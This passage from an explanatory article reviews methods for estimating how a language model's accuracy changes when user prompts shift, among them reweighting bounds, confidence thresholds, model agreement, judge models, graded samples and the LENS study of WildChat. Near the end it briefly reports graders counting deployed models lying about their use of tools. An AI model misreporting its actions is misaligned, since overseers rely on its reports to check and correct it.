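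Measuring more about each prompt leaves less information out but can make the estimate less precise. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) describes this as a trade-off between fidelity and overlap. Dense embeddings help predict the outcome, which lowers σ, but tend to produce extreme weights, which raises ν. In the example, separating definitions from reviews removes the bias entirely but raises the mean squared weight from 2 to 4.4, so the effective size of a 1,000-prompt sample falls from 500 to 227.

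### The test on altered mathematics problems

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael applied the bound to GPT-4.1 on mathematics problems. The source was MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. The targets came from MATH-Perturb, which alters MATH problems in two ways. The simple version changes surface details such as the numbers, and the hard version changes the reasoning needed to solve the problems. The researchers expected GPT-4.1 to have seen MATH during training but not the altered problems.

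They had target grades, so they could compare each estimate with actual performance. The doubly robust estimate overestimated performance on both versions, and by more on the hard one. They computed it using descriptions of the problems from several sources, including word-category lexicons, the older encoders BERT, RoBERTa and MiniLM, and GPT-4.1 itself.

For the hard version, most of the weaker descriptions gave a ν² close to 1. A value of 1 would mean that the prompts had not shifted and that the effective sample was as large as the real one, so a developer relying on these descriptions would have concluded that the old grades were nearly as good as new ones. GPT-4.1's own representation gave a much larger ν². One lexicon, Empath, gave a large negative value. A mean of squares cannot be negative, but the estimation procedure can produce a negative value when the weights are badly wrong.

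So a large effective sample size may mean either that the prompts have hardly changed or that the encoder can't represent the change. Comparing encoders can expose the second problem, as it did here, but encoders that agree may all be missing the same change.

The researchers then increased the product ρ · C_Y · C_D until the worst case matched GPT-4.1's true performance. It had to be much larger for the hard version than for the simple one, which fits the idea that changed reasoning is harder to capture than changed numbers. For the hard version, GPT-4.1's representation had the narrowest range and the lowest upper limit. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael take this as evidence that GPT-4.1 captures more of the difference between the two sets.

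Some of that advantage may come from how the required product is calculated. It is the error in the estimate divided by σν, so a larger ν makes it smaller even if the estimate is no more accurate. With the same error and the same σ, quadrupling ν² halves the product. The claim that GPT-4.1 captures the changed reasoning would also need evidence that its estimate is closer to the truth, or that its weights follow the change in reasoning rather than some other difference.

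A match between the worst case and the true performance does not validate the bound, because a large enough product will produce one whenever the estimate is optimistic. Testing the bound requires fixing the product before anyone sees the target grades, then checking how often the bound holds.

Memorisation would be a harder problem. If GPT-4.1 did well on MATH partly because it had memorised the answers, the missing variable would be whether a problem was in the training data. Overlap would fail completely on this variable, because all of the source problems would have been in the training data and none of the altered ones would. No weighting of the MATH grades could then be used to estimate how the model does on problems it has not seen.

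### Choosing a strength for what is missing

Without target grades, the developer has to assume a value for ρ · C_Y · C_D or benchmark it against available variables. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael suggest treating a richer representation as complete and measuring what a simpler one leaves out. If no richer representation exists, the developer can remove features from the current one and measure the effect.

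If the developer in the example ignored the topics, the estimated loss on Q would be 0.16 instead of 0.28, and a product of 0.33 accounts for the difference. Assuming that the variables still missing are as strong as the topics, the worst-case loss is 0.28 + 0.33 × 0.49 = 0.44, where 0.49 is σν. Accuracy is then at least 0.56. This limit holds, as the actual accuracy is 0.60, because the distinction between definitions and reviews is weaker than the topics, with a product of 0.24. If it had been sufficiently stronger, the same procedure would have produced a false limit, and the ungraded prompts would not have revealed the error.

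The product has no obvious default value. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael also used the worst case as a training objective for simple models, which they tested on two real shifts. The first was from texts with positive intent to texts with negative intent, for a model that predicted how positive a sentence would seem to readers. The second was from Reddit to Gab, another social network, for a model that detected hate speech. In both cases, accounting for missing variables improved performance on the target up to a point, after which more caution made it worse. The best value of the product was about 0.8 for the sentences and 0.06 for the hate speech.

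## Judging from the model's answers or from a few new labels

On the same new prompts, one model may lose 12 points of accuracy while another loses none. A third approach accounts for this by running the model on the target prompts and estimating from its answers how often it is wrong.

### Confidence as an estimate of accuracy

Researchers first developed these methods for classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of answers and give each one a probability. The highest probability is the classifier's confidence. The simplest method, average confidence, estimates accuracy on the target prompts as the mean confidence on those prompts. It assumes that confidence is calibrated on Q, meaning that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues point out in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) that networks calibrated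 on source data are rarely calibrated on a new domain.

Suppose the model in the coding and legal example has an average confidence of 0.95 on coding prompts, where its accuracy is 0.9, and 0.75 on legal prompts, where its accuracy is 0.6. Its average confidence on Q is then 0.83, while its accuracy is 0.72. The difference of confidences method is meant to correct for this overconfidence by subtracting the fall in average confidence from the old accuracy. Confidence falls from 0.91 on P to 0.83 on Q, so the estimate is 0.84 − 0.08 = 0.76. This would be exact if the model were equally overconfident on P and Q, but it is too high here because the model is more overconfident on legal prompts and Q has more of them.

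Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence (ATC), which has three steps:

1. Give each graded source answer a score, such as the model's confidence or the negative entropy of its probabilities.
2. Find the threshold at which the share of source answers scoring above it equals the accuracy on the source.
3. Run the model on the target prompts and report the share of answers that score above the same threshold.

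Some answers above the threshold will be wrong and some below it will be right. The estimate is exact when these two groups are the same size. The second step makes them equal on P, and ATC assumes they stay equal on Q. If 92% of coding answers and 52% of legal answers score above the threshold, the share on P is 0.84, as required, but the estimate for Q is 0.68, which is too low.

In tests on a small fine-tuned language model, ATC's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 1.6 percentage points on product reviews and 7.1 on toxic comments. Estimates from average confidence were off by 2.4 and 11.0 points, even after Garg and colleagues calibrated the model's confidence on the source data. Reweighting the source grades by the model's confidence did about as well as average confidence.

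ATC did worse when the target contained kinds of examples the source lacked. On photographs of living things, its average error was 4.2 points for familiar subgroups and 11.4 for new ones. Medical prompts would pose the same problem in the running example.

Garg and colleagues also prove that no method works for every kind of shift. The same source grades and target prompts can result from a covariate shift or from a shift that changes how common each right answer is but not the mix of prompts that go with each answer. The model's accuracy on the target differs between the two cases, so any method that is right about one will be wrong about the other.

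### Agreement between models

If two models answer a question differently, at least one of them is wrong, so researchers have used how often two training runs disagree to estimate the error rate. In Garg and colleagues' tests, the estimate was off by 17.9 points on the reviews and 16.7 on the comments, because models trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes.

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, use agreement less directly. Researchers already knew that if they plot many models' accuracy on P against their accuracy on Q, the points often fall close to a straight line. Baek and colleagues found that agreement between pairs of models then falls close to nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no grades, so a developer can estimate the line from agreement and use it for accuracy:

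1. Collect several models and measure each one's accuracy on P.
2. For each pair, measure how often they give the same answer on P and on Q.
3. Convert all of these rates with the probit transform, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which makes the relation straighter.
4. Fit a line to the agreement rates. If the fit is close, apply its slope and intercept to the model's accuracy on P.

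An accuracy of 0.84 becomes 0.99 after the transform. If the fitted line has a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of −0.31, the prediction for Q is 0.585, which converts back to an accuracy of 0.72.

On eight image shifts where agreement followed a line, a refined version of this method had average errors between 0.3 and 3.9 percentage points. On two others where agreement did not follow a line, the errors were about 5 points. A developer can see a poor fit without any target grades, which is an advantage over ATC. But a good fit does not guarantee small errors, because if the correct answer to every target question were reversed, the models would agree exactly as often as before and the line would not move.

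The method also needs models whose errors differ enough. This is a problem for language models, because developers often make several versions by lightly fine-tuning one pretrained model. Saxena, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that shuffling the training data, or giving each version a different part of it, left the versions agreeing too often on the target. Starting each version with a different random final layer fixed this, as did combining versions of different pretrained models.

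With such a collection, they compared the methods on finding answers in a passage (the first three rows below) and on judging whether one sentence follows from another (the last row). The errors are percentages of the true score:

| Target | Agreement line | ATC | Average confidence | Difference of confidences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit passages | 3.6 | 19.1 | 30.9 | 9.2 |
| Amazon passages | 3.6 | 24.4 | 34.9 | 7.3 |
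| New York Times passages | 1.6 | 4.0 | 26.0 | 2.8 |
| New sentence pairs | 2.9 | 6.3 | 3.8 | 8.4 |

The confidence methods were at some disadvantage on the passages because they were designed for choosing one label, and an answer in a passage needs both a start and an end. The result also has limited relevance to current chatbots. Saxena and colleagues report that agreement did not reliably predict performance for pretrained models without fine-tuning, and they did not study long answers.

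### Token probabilities in current language models

A chatbot gives a probability for each token rather than a single confidence score, and these probabilities depend on wording as well as content. If it always gives the same answer but is equally likely to write it as "two months" or "2 months", its token probabilities will be low.

In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) tested whether token probabilities are still useful. They ran nine open models, with 3 to 20 billion parameters, on ten mathematics and science benchmarks. At each token they computed the entropy of the 20 most likely continuations, and they summarised each answer with 17 statistics, such as the mean and maximum entropy. They trained a small classifier on graded answers from one to four benchmarks to predict whether an answer was right. They then averaged its predictions to estimate accuracy on the other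 benchmarks. They also applied ATC to each statistic separately.

ATC using the maximum entropy had a median error of 8 percentage points across models and choices of graded benchmarks. ATC using other statistics had median errors as high as 20 points, and the trained classifier in its standard configuration had a median error of 13. The choice of graded benchmarks mattered more than the design of the classifier. With one graded benchmark, median errors ranged from 20 to 27 points depending on the model, and with four they ranged from 6 to 16. Estimates were worse when the benchmarks were all easy or all hard, because they then contained few incorrect answers or few correct ones.

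The errors are large partly because the same statistic can mean different things on different prompts. For GPT-OSS 20B, a lower average token probability was a sign of a wrong answer on olympiad problems but of a right answer on GSM8K, a set of simpler word problems. A threshold for this statistic fitted to one of these benchmarks would fail on the other.

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro also tested real user prompts, sorted into 11 categories. A judge model, which is a language model prompted to grade answers, scored each answer from 1 to 10. They trained the method on ten categories and predicted the score for the remaining one. For four of the nine models, the correlation between predicted and actual category scores was between 0.79 and 0.91. For the other five, it ranged from −0.22 to 0.54 and was never distinguishable from zero. The method can therefore identify the weaker categories for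 some models, but a developer would need grades to find out whether it works for their model. The correlations also don't show whether the predicted scores were at the right level.

These tests compared ways of reading the model's answers and did not include a distance between prompts. An older comparison, *To Annotate or Not* (Elsahar and Gallé, 2019), included one. It used a classifier-based divergence, confidence measures and reverse classification accuracy to predict drops in performance on sentiment classification and on labelling words in sentences. It reports errors in the predicted drop as low as about 2%, but for models much smaller than current ones.

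*Operadic consistency* (2026) predicts a model's accuracy from how consistent its answers are, to within about 3 points on average. It does so by fitting a line to eleven other models whose accuracy on the same questions is known. This helps a developer who wants to test a new model on old questions, but it doesn't solve the problem of prompt shift, where an existing model is given new questions.

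### Stated confidence and agreement between samples

Developers can also ask the model how confident it is, which works even if its provider hides the token probabilities. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 15 frontier models, using the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models scored worse than a baseline of random guessing with suitably low confidence.

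Another option is to sample several answers to the same prompt and see whether they agree. Comparing their exact wording would count "two months" and "2 months" as different, so researchers group answers by meaning, often using a model that judges whether one text implies another. *PIE* (2025) uses the number of groups as one of its confidence signals. Semantic entropy also accounts for the size of each group. If seven of ten answers to the landlord question give two months' notice, two give one month and one gives six weeks, the semantic entropy is 0.80 nats, compared with zero if all ten agree.

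The model may still be wrong when all ten answers agree. If the law has changed since the model was trained, it may give the old notice period every time, and semantic entropy will be zero even though every answer is wrong.

Agreement between samples can rank answers well without giving the right probabilities. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) tested a sampling method called SelfCheckGPT on Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model. On one benchmark, SelfCheckGPT ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 80% of the time, compared with 63% for the best method based on token probabilities. But its confidence differed from the actual success rate by an average of 29 percentage points, so averaging that confidence to estimate the model's accuracy could give a badly wrong result.

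Training on graded or sampled answers can correct some of this, and agreement seems to stay better calibrated after a shift than token probabilities do. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrated an agreement-based method on some languages and tested it on others. The method's average calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. Its formal guarantee no longer applies after such a shift, as the paper acknowledges.

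In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), researchers trained ten models to predict their own accuracy on one set of questions and tested them on that set and four others. They measured how far each test question lay from its 100 nearest training questions in an embedding space. The models' confidence was closer to their true accuracy on questions near the training questions, and closer to how consistently they gave the same answer on questions further away. Prompt distance could help a developer decide when to distrust confidence, even if it cannot predict accuracy by itself.

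### Judge models on unfamiliar prompts

All of these signals come from the model under test, and *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that this makes them less reliable as the shift grows. A separate judge model avoids that dependence and can grade open-ended answers, but it may be used on prompts where nobody has checked its grades. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reviews evidence that a judge can agree closely with people on one benchmark and fail on prompts from another distribution.

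How closely a judge model agrees with people depends on what it is judging. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five judge models and three people rated answers to cultural questions. Agreement between the judges and the people was 88% as high as agreement among the people on factual quality, but only 58% and 66% as high on two more subjective criteria. If a developer checks a judge on factual questions and users then start asking for advice on personal writing, the earlier check may no longer apply.

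High agreement can also mislead when one grade is much more common than the other. Two judges that each mark a random 95% of answers safe will agree 90.5% of the time. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found this pattern in real judges and recommends measures that subtract the agreement expected by chance.

Responses to some prompts are hard for anyone to grade. In *SciIntBench* (2026), three people checked 1,000 responses to prompts about research integrity, framed in five ways. The automated judges agreed least with people on covert prompts, where people also agreed least with one another. Agreement was still high overall, so a judge can still be useful when the framing is unfamiliar.

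Correcting a judge's scores with grades from P can fail on Q even if the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose a judge passes 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. It passes 83% of answers on P, where accuracy is 84%, so a developer might add one point to its scores. On Q, where accuracy is 72%, it passes 74%, and the added point raises the estimate to 75%. The developer should have subtracted two points instead, because the right correction depends on the share of answers that are wrong, which is larger on Q.

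*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that most of the estimators it compares have this fault, and uses one that depends only on how the judge treats right and wrong answers:

accuracy = (share passed − false pass rate) / (true pass rate − false pass rate)

For Q, this gives (0.74 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.72. But suppose the judge passes 10% of wrong coding answers and 30% of wrong legal ones. Its false pass rate is still 20% on P but about 27% on Q, so the formula gives 0.75 instead of 0.72. Detecting this error requires people to grade some answers from Q.

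### Grading a random sample

Developers who can do that may not need anything else. If they draw 400 prompts at random from the target log and grade the model's answers, and the accuracy is near 0.72, the 95% interval is

±1.96 × √(0.72 × 0.28 / 400) = ±0.044

This makes no assumption about P, overlap, the kind of shift or the model's confidence. The formula relies on a normal approximation, but Hoeffding's inequality gives a guaranteed margin of ±0.068 without one. If the old score came from 1,000 graded prompts, the interval around the performance gap of 0.12 is about ±0.05, which excludes zero.

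Grading a random sample of answers also detects changes that nobody thought to look for. When contract reviews became more common among the legal prompts, reweighting by topic gave an estimate of 0.72, but the true accuracy was 0.60. A random sample would include about the right share of contract reviews even if the developer had no category for them, so an estimate from 400 graded answers would usually fall between 0.55 and 0.65. If the law has changed, graders who know the new law will mark outdated answers wrong.

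Even a very small sample of graded answers compares well with the methods that use no target grades. When accuracy is 0.72, grading about 20 randomly chosen answers gives an estimate with an average error of 8 percentage points, the same as the median error of the best ATC variant in Memoli Buffa and Del Corro's test. At five minutes per answer, the grading takes less than two hours. Automatic estimates make more sense when a developer has hundreds of categories to watch or needs a new estimate every hour.

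The sample has to be random, the graders have to be right, and Q has to stay the same long enough for the result to be useful. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many grades. With ten topics and 40 grades each, the interval for a single topic is about ±0.14. Measuring rare failures takes far larger samples.

### Combining human and automatic grades

Prediction-powered inference uses a judge to get more precision from the same number of human grades. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes the idea as accepting that judges are biased and correcting for the bias statistically. The developer has a judge score many target answers, has people grade a random few, and computes

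estimate = average judge score on the many + average (human grade − judge score) on the few

With the judge that passes 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, the average judge score on Q is 0.74 and the average correction is −0.02, so the estimate is 0.72. This estimate is right on average even if the judge is bad, because the correction measures the judge's error on the target itself.

The gain in precision depends on how often the judge and the people disagree. With 400 human grades and 10,000 other answers scored by this judge, the interval shrinks from ±0.044 to ±0.031, about as narrow as 810 human grades alone would give. A judge that passed 72% of answers at random would instead widen the interval to ±0.063. Developers can limit this widening by giving a weak judge's scores less weight.

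*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) used the method to rank models on three benchmarks. With human-quality labels for 5% of the questions, its intervals contained the true value between 89% and 95% of the time. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applied it to a question-answering model whose prompts gradually changed. The error rate passed the allowed level at step 280, but the method did not raise an alarm until about step 500, only slightly earlier than monitoring with labels alone, which took until about step 530.

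Active testing instead chooses which answers people should grade. The best choice, Neyman allocation, gives each group of prompts a share of the grades proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its losses. In the running example, 284 of the 400 grades would go to legal prompts, and the interval would shrink only from ±0.044 to ±0.041. The gain is larger when errors are concentrated. If a model is right 99% of the time on 90% of prompts but only half the time on the difficult remainder, giving that remainder 36% of the grades shrinks the interval from ±0.023 to ±0.014.

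The developer then weights each group by its share of the target, so the extra grades for difficult prompts do not bias the average. Because the developer chose how to sample, the developer knows these weights exactly, unlike the importance weights that connect P to Q. A bad guess about which prompts are difficult makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, as long as every prompt had some chance of selection.

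Guessing well used to take too much computation when the model being tested was large. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) make the guesses with a smaller model. They give it a few solved examples in its prompt and never update it. They found that this often works even without running the large model on the prompts before choosing which ones to label. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) extends active testing to generated answers. Its method did better than random sampling on several benchmarks and came close to an ideal allocation.

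### When nobody can grade the answers

Before a launch, the target prompts don't exist. A developer can collect prompts from trial users and grade 400 of the model's answers, but this measures accuracy on the trial users' prompts, and the wider public may ask for other things. Confidence methods have the same limitation because they also need target prompts to run the model on.

A developer may have no right to read users' private prompts, but software could still compute the entropy of each answer and report only an average. The developer could also ask users for permission to grade their conversations, which allows a direct check. However, users who agree may send different prompts from those who refuse, which introduces another shift.

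For some tasks, people cannot tell whether an answer is right, or can't tell until much later. The available graders may be unable to check a long proof, and a business plan may take years to succeed or fail. More sampling doesn't help if the grades are unreliable, and prediction-powered inference would correct the judge towards the graders' mistakes. The developer can check a judge or a confidence score on easier tasks of the same kind, but has to assume that it works equally well on the harder ones.

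## Does distance track performance on real user prompts?

Seegmiller and Preum ran the most direct test so far. They measured distances between groups of real user prompts, then checked how well models trained on one group handled prompts from another. They call their method LENS (LLM Evaluation under Natural prompt Shift).

Their prompts come from *WildChat* (2024), a collection of conversations with people who got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats. The logs run from April 2023 to May 2024. They record the time of each conversation, the user's state and country, and a hashed IP address, which is a scrambled code that stands in for the real address. Seegmiller and Preum kept 479,000 unique English prompts, each the opening message of a conversation, together with ChatGPT's first reply. They divided these in three ways:

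- **Time.** They sorted the prompts by date into 12 equal "months". The source is a sample from all months up to some point, and the target is a later month.
- **User group.** They treated each hashed IP address as one user and formed eight groups, based on when users first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day.
- **Place.** They used nine locations: California, Massachusetts, Michigan, New York, Pennsylvania, Krasnodar Krai, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo.

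This gave 192 source-target pairs. They fine-tuned three base models (Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B) to imitate ChatGPT's replies to samples of 10,000 prompts, or 5,000 for places. They used LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights, and produced 81 models. For each pair and base model, a model trained on the source and an oracle trained on the target both answered 100 target prompts. GPT-4o then chose the better answer or declared a tie.

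| | Time | User group | Place | Random samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 64 | 56 | 72 | 72 |
| MAUVE (lower means more shift) | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| Δ-score (lower means more shift) | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| BLEU (lower means more shift) | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Perplexity (higher means more shift) | 0.0100 | 0.0075 | 0.0186 | 0.0086 |
| Source model loses | 44% | 87% | 88% | – |
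| Source model wins | 37% | 2% | 1% | – |
| Tie | 16% | 9% | 9% | – |

The outcomes add up to 97% or 98%, and the paper does not explain the rest. The results were similar for all three base models, and the largest did no better than the others.

### What a 73% loss rate means

The paper's headline figure, an average loss of 73%, is the share of comparisons that the source models lost. It doesn't measure how much worse their answers were, so the loss rate would be 100% even if the judge found every oracle answer only very slightly better.

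The figure also measures the oracle gap rather than the performance gap. LENS does not report how well the models do on prompts from their own source, so its results cannot show whether performance fell.

A loss rate also needs a baseline, which here is how often each of two equally good models would lose to the other. On the time axis, about 81% of comparisons had a winner, so the baseline is about 41%. The source models lost 44%, only slightly more. For user groups and places, the baseline is about 45%, and the source models lost almost twice that.

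Part of the contrast between the axes comes from how Seegmiller and Preum trained the oracles. The oracle for a target month trains on prompts from every month up to and including that month. When the target is the last of the 12 months, only about a twelfth of the oracle's prompts come from it. If the source model trained on the other eleven months, the two models trained on nearly the same mix of prompts. For user groups and places, however, the oracle trains only on prompts from the target, and the source model trains on no prompts from the target. We therefore can't tell from these results whether a change of users matters more than the passage of time.

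### Comparing the distances with the losses

Distance is a poor predictor of how the three axes rank by loss. By all four measures, prompts shift less between user groups than over time, yet the loss rate for user groups is about twice as high.

The different oracles could explain why time has the lowest loss rate, but they can't explain the comparison between user groups and places, which use the same kind of oracle. The average MAUVE is 0.61 for user groups, a moderate shift, and 0.05 for places, close to no overlap, but their loss rates differ by only one percentage point.

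Seegmiller and Preum report that distance and loss often rise and fall together within each axis. Over time, both grow as the lag between source and target increases. Their example for places is a model trained on prompts from Tokyo and tested on prompts from California. MAUVE for this pair is 0.54, far above the average for places, and the loss rate is 77% instead of 88%. With 300 judgements (100 for each base model), the standard error is about 2.4 points, so the difference is probably real.

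The paper gives no correlation coefficient for any axis. It refers readers to supplementary files for the results for individual pairs, but a preview of Seegmiller and Preum's conference page lists only the paper and a checklist. As of May 2026, their code repository, *pkseeg/lens* (2026), showed a single commit, the note "Code TBD" and no results for individual pairs.

Still, the published standard deviations limit how strong the relation can be. Even if every pair had the same true loss rate, the measured rates would differ by chance because each is based on 100 prompts. The table compares that expected variation with the variation Seegmiller and Preum reported across pairs, for each base model:

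| Axis | Reported standard deviation of loss rate | Expected from chance alone | Standard deviation of MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 points for all three models | 5.0 points | 0.17 to 0.18 |
| User group | 2 to 4 points | 3.3 points | 0.18 to 0.20 |
| Place | 4 to 5 points | 3.2 points | 0.10 to 0.11 |

For time and user groups, chance can account for nearly all of the variation in loss rates, even though MAUVE varied a lot from pair to pair. Allowing for rounding, the true loss rates over time have a standard deviation of at most about 2.4 points. Averaging many pairs with the same lag can reveal a trend that single pairs are too noisy to show, but any such trend must be shallow. The longest lags occur only when the target is one of the last months, so anything unusual about the prompts in those months would look like an effect of lag.

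For places, the loss rates vary somewhat more than chance would predict. But most pairs of places have a MAUVE near zero, and California and Tokyo are a rare exception. If their MAUVE is about 0.54 in both directions, they account for roughly half of the variance in MAUVE across all 72 pairs, so a correlation for places would largely depend on that pair.

### Why the lopsided losses need replication

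Win rates of 1% and 2% are surprising because the competing models start from the same base and are trained a little further to imitate the same chatbot's answers to English prompts. Differences in overall quality between the models can't explain the result. Each place is the source in some pairs and the target in others, and a generally better model would win on other places' prompts as well as its own.

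*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) tested how training on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers to their own prompts, affects performance on Arena prompts. It fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on several mixes of data and compared each version with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons, and the version trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to infer one match-up from others, the version without Arena data should beat the other about 24% of the time. The source models in LENS won only about 6% of the time for user groups and places, even with ties counted as half a win.

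One possible cause is near-copies of the same prompt. Seegmiller and Preum removed only exact duplicates, so variants of the same template remain. If some variants are in the oracle's training set and others are in the test set, the oracle has been trained on how ChatGPT answered almost the same request.

The example prompts suggest that this happened. In their manual analysis, Seegmiller and Preum repeatedly found that high-volume users had submitted variants of one template, which asked for a very short reply to a message. Two of their typical prompts from Pennsylvania ask for scripts about college sports, and two from Massachusetts ask for a "vividly detailed" story. A few prolific users may therefore have written most of the prompts from a given place. Templates could also affect comparisons over time. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for exploring chat logs, reports a distinct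 cluster of WildChat prompts that generate instructions for Midjourney, an image generator. One of the later prompts that LENS uses to illustrate change over time is a template of this kind.

Prompts repeat in the Arena logs too, as they do in WildChat, with 7.3% of the Arena prompts from December 2024 appearing again word for word in January 2025. The mix also changed, as non-English prompts grew from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model trained on recent logs can therefore do better both because its training data reflects the new mix and because that data includes some of the same prompts.

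Templates probably don't explain everything, though. Seegmiller and Preum found that low-volume users sent much more varied prompts, but the loss rate was about the same for nearly every pair of user groups. Identifying users by IP address should also make the groups more alike, because a person whose address changes can end up in two groups, and both models may then train on that person's prompts.

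A judge that preferred the first answer it saw could produce lopsided results if the oracle's answer always came first. But the same judge gave nearly even results over time, so this explanation would require a different procedure on the other axes. A software error that affected only user groups and places would also fit the pattern. The reported computing time also leaves some doubt about the training procedure. At an average of two GPU hours each, 81 models would take 162 GPU hours, but the paper reports 774.

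LENS uses random samples as a control for distance but reports no such control for the loss rate. A replication could add one by training two models on separate random samples from the same user group and comparing them on a third sample. Neither should win much more often than the other. The replication should also keep all of a user's prompts on the same side of the split, and test each model on its own source prompts to calculate the performance gap.

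### New users or changing habits?

Shifts over time and shifts between user groups may partly overlap, since prompts can change over time because new users join. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, separated the two using logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They sampled conversations daily between April and September 2024 and followed about 12,000 users who joined during that period.

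Across all conversations, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2%, while requests to write text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. The complexity of individual users' messages, as measured by sentence length, rose by only 6% to 10% over their time with the chatbot. The corresponding changes across all conversations were about three times as large, and the differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large. Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that most of the drift came from new users who behaved differently from earlier ones. A developer may therefore see a larger shift after reaching a new group of customers than after another six months with the same ones.

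Individual users' prompting habits do change somewhat. *Show or Tell?* (2026) found that people's requests to chatbots included more context over time, and that individual users tried different ways of asking before settling into a consistent one. This fits the longer, more detailed prompts that Seegmiller and Preum saw in later months.

Hicke and Tomlinson also compared Copilot with a larger version of WildChat and found that WildChat does not represent typical chatbot use. It has too many highly active users and many templated prompts that look more like automated requests than conversations. Some trends also went in opposite directions in the two datasets. For example, requests for more complex research rose from 12.7% to 19.2% in Copilot but fell from 22.7% to 11.3% in WildChat. The distances in LENS may therefore be a poor guide to how much prompts shift for an ordinary chatbot, even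 if they are measured correctly.

### Text that drifts away from the training data

Studies that grade answers as right or wrong avoid the problems of comparing models with an oracle. In *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) tested how models perform when people have edited the passage a question refers to. They took questions about Wikipedia passages from six benchmarks and replaced each passage with other versions from the article's edit history, after checking that those versions still contained the answer.

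The study used eight models with public training data, so it could measure how similar each edited passage was to text on the same subject in the model's training data. It excluded questions that a model could answer without the passage. The models' accuracy generally fell as similarity fell. For OLMo 2 7B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, it dropped from 71.1% for the most similar passages to 12.5% for the least similar. People's accuracy showed no consistent decline, so the edits had probably not made the questions harder.

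The 12.5% is far below the 50% expected from guessing, possibly because of how Wu and colleagues selected the questions. They kept only questions that the model got wrong without the passage, so a model that ignored the passage and repeated its earlier answer would get nearly all of them wrong. The result suggests that the model relied more on its earlier answer when the passage looked unfamiliar. A chatbot would not necessarily fall to 12.5% on ordinary questions about an edited article.

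Across models and benchmarks, the correlation between similarity and accuracy averaged 0.68, with a standard deviation of 0.29. This is the clearest evidence here that distance from the training data can track performance. However, Wu and colleagues calculated each correlation from the average accuracy in up to ten similarity ranges, which removes most of the variation between individual questions. On average, accuracy fell by about 6.6 percentage points for each 0.1 drop in similarity (a slope of about 66), but it fell by only about 2.4 points on HotpotQA, where questions require combining facts from several passages.

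The same distance can therefore affect tasks differently, as earlier research on changes over time also found. *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (2021) tested models on eight tasks with training and test data from different periods. Accuracy could fall at different rates on two tasks that used the same kind of text. *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models* (2023) trained T5-small on one month of data after another. Its performance at predicting political affiliation in a given year peaked as training reached the end of that year and then declined. But when it was trained to predict the text of news articles, it kept improving on every year, including those that training had already passed.

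### Newer models on ChatGPT traffic

The models in these studies are much smaller and less capable than those most people use now. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 series on real ChatGPT conversations to predict how often a new model would misbehave after release, for instance by producing hateful content or lying about its use of tools. Their method takes conversations with the previous model, removes the final reply and has the new model write another. An automated grader then checks the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

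One of their comparisons changed only the prompts. They had GPT-5.4 reply to conversations from its own period of use and to conversations from when its predecessor, GPT-5.2, was in use, with the same test environment and graders. The difference in misbehaviour rates is therefore a performance gap in the sense used here, with each instance of misbehaviour counting as a loss of 1. The largest change in any category was a factor of about 2.5. This is small in absolute terms because most of these failures are rare. Hateful content, for example, occurred in 39 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, so even a 2.5-fold change would alter the average loss by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

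Prompts can also shift within a few months. In a typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more during a single model's deployment than from one deployment to the next. OpenAI changed its system prompts during these periods, which could also have contributed to the variation. Williams and colleagues still suggest sampling from the most recent traffic.

They also tried much older prompts by having GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 reply to 100,000 WildChat conversations. Predictions based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on recent traffic. That gap is smaller than one might expect after two or three years of change in how people use chatbots.

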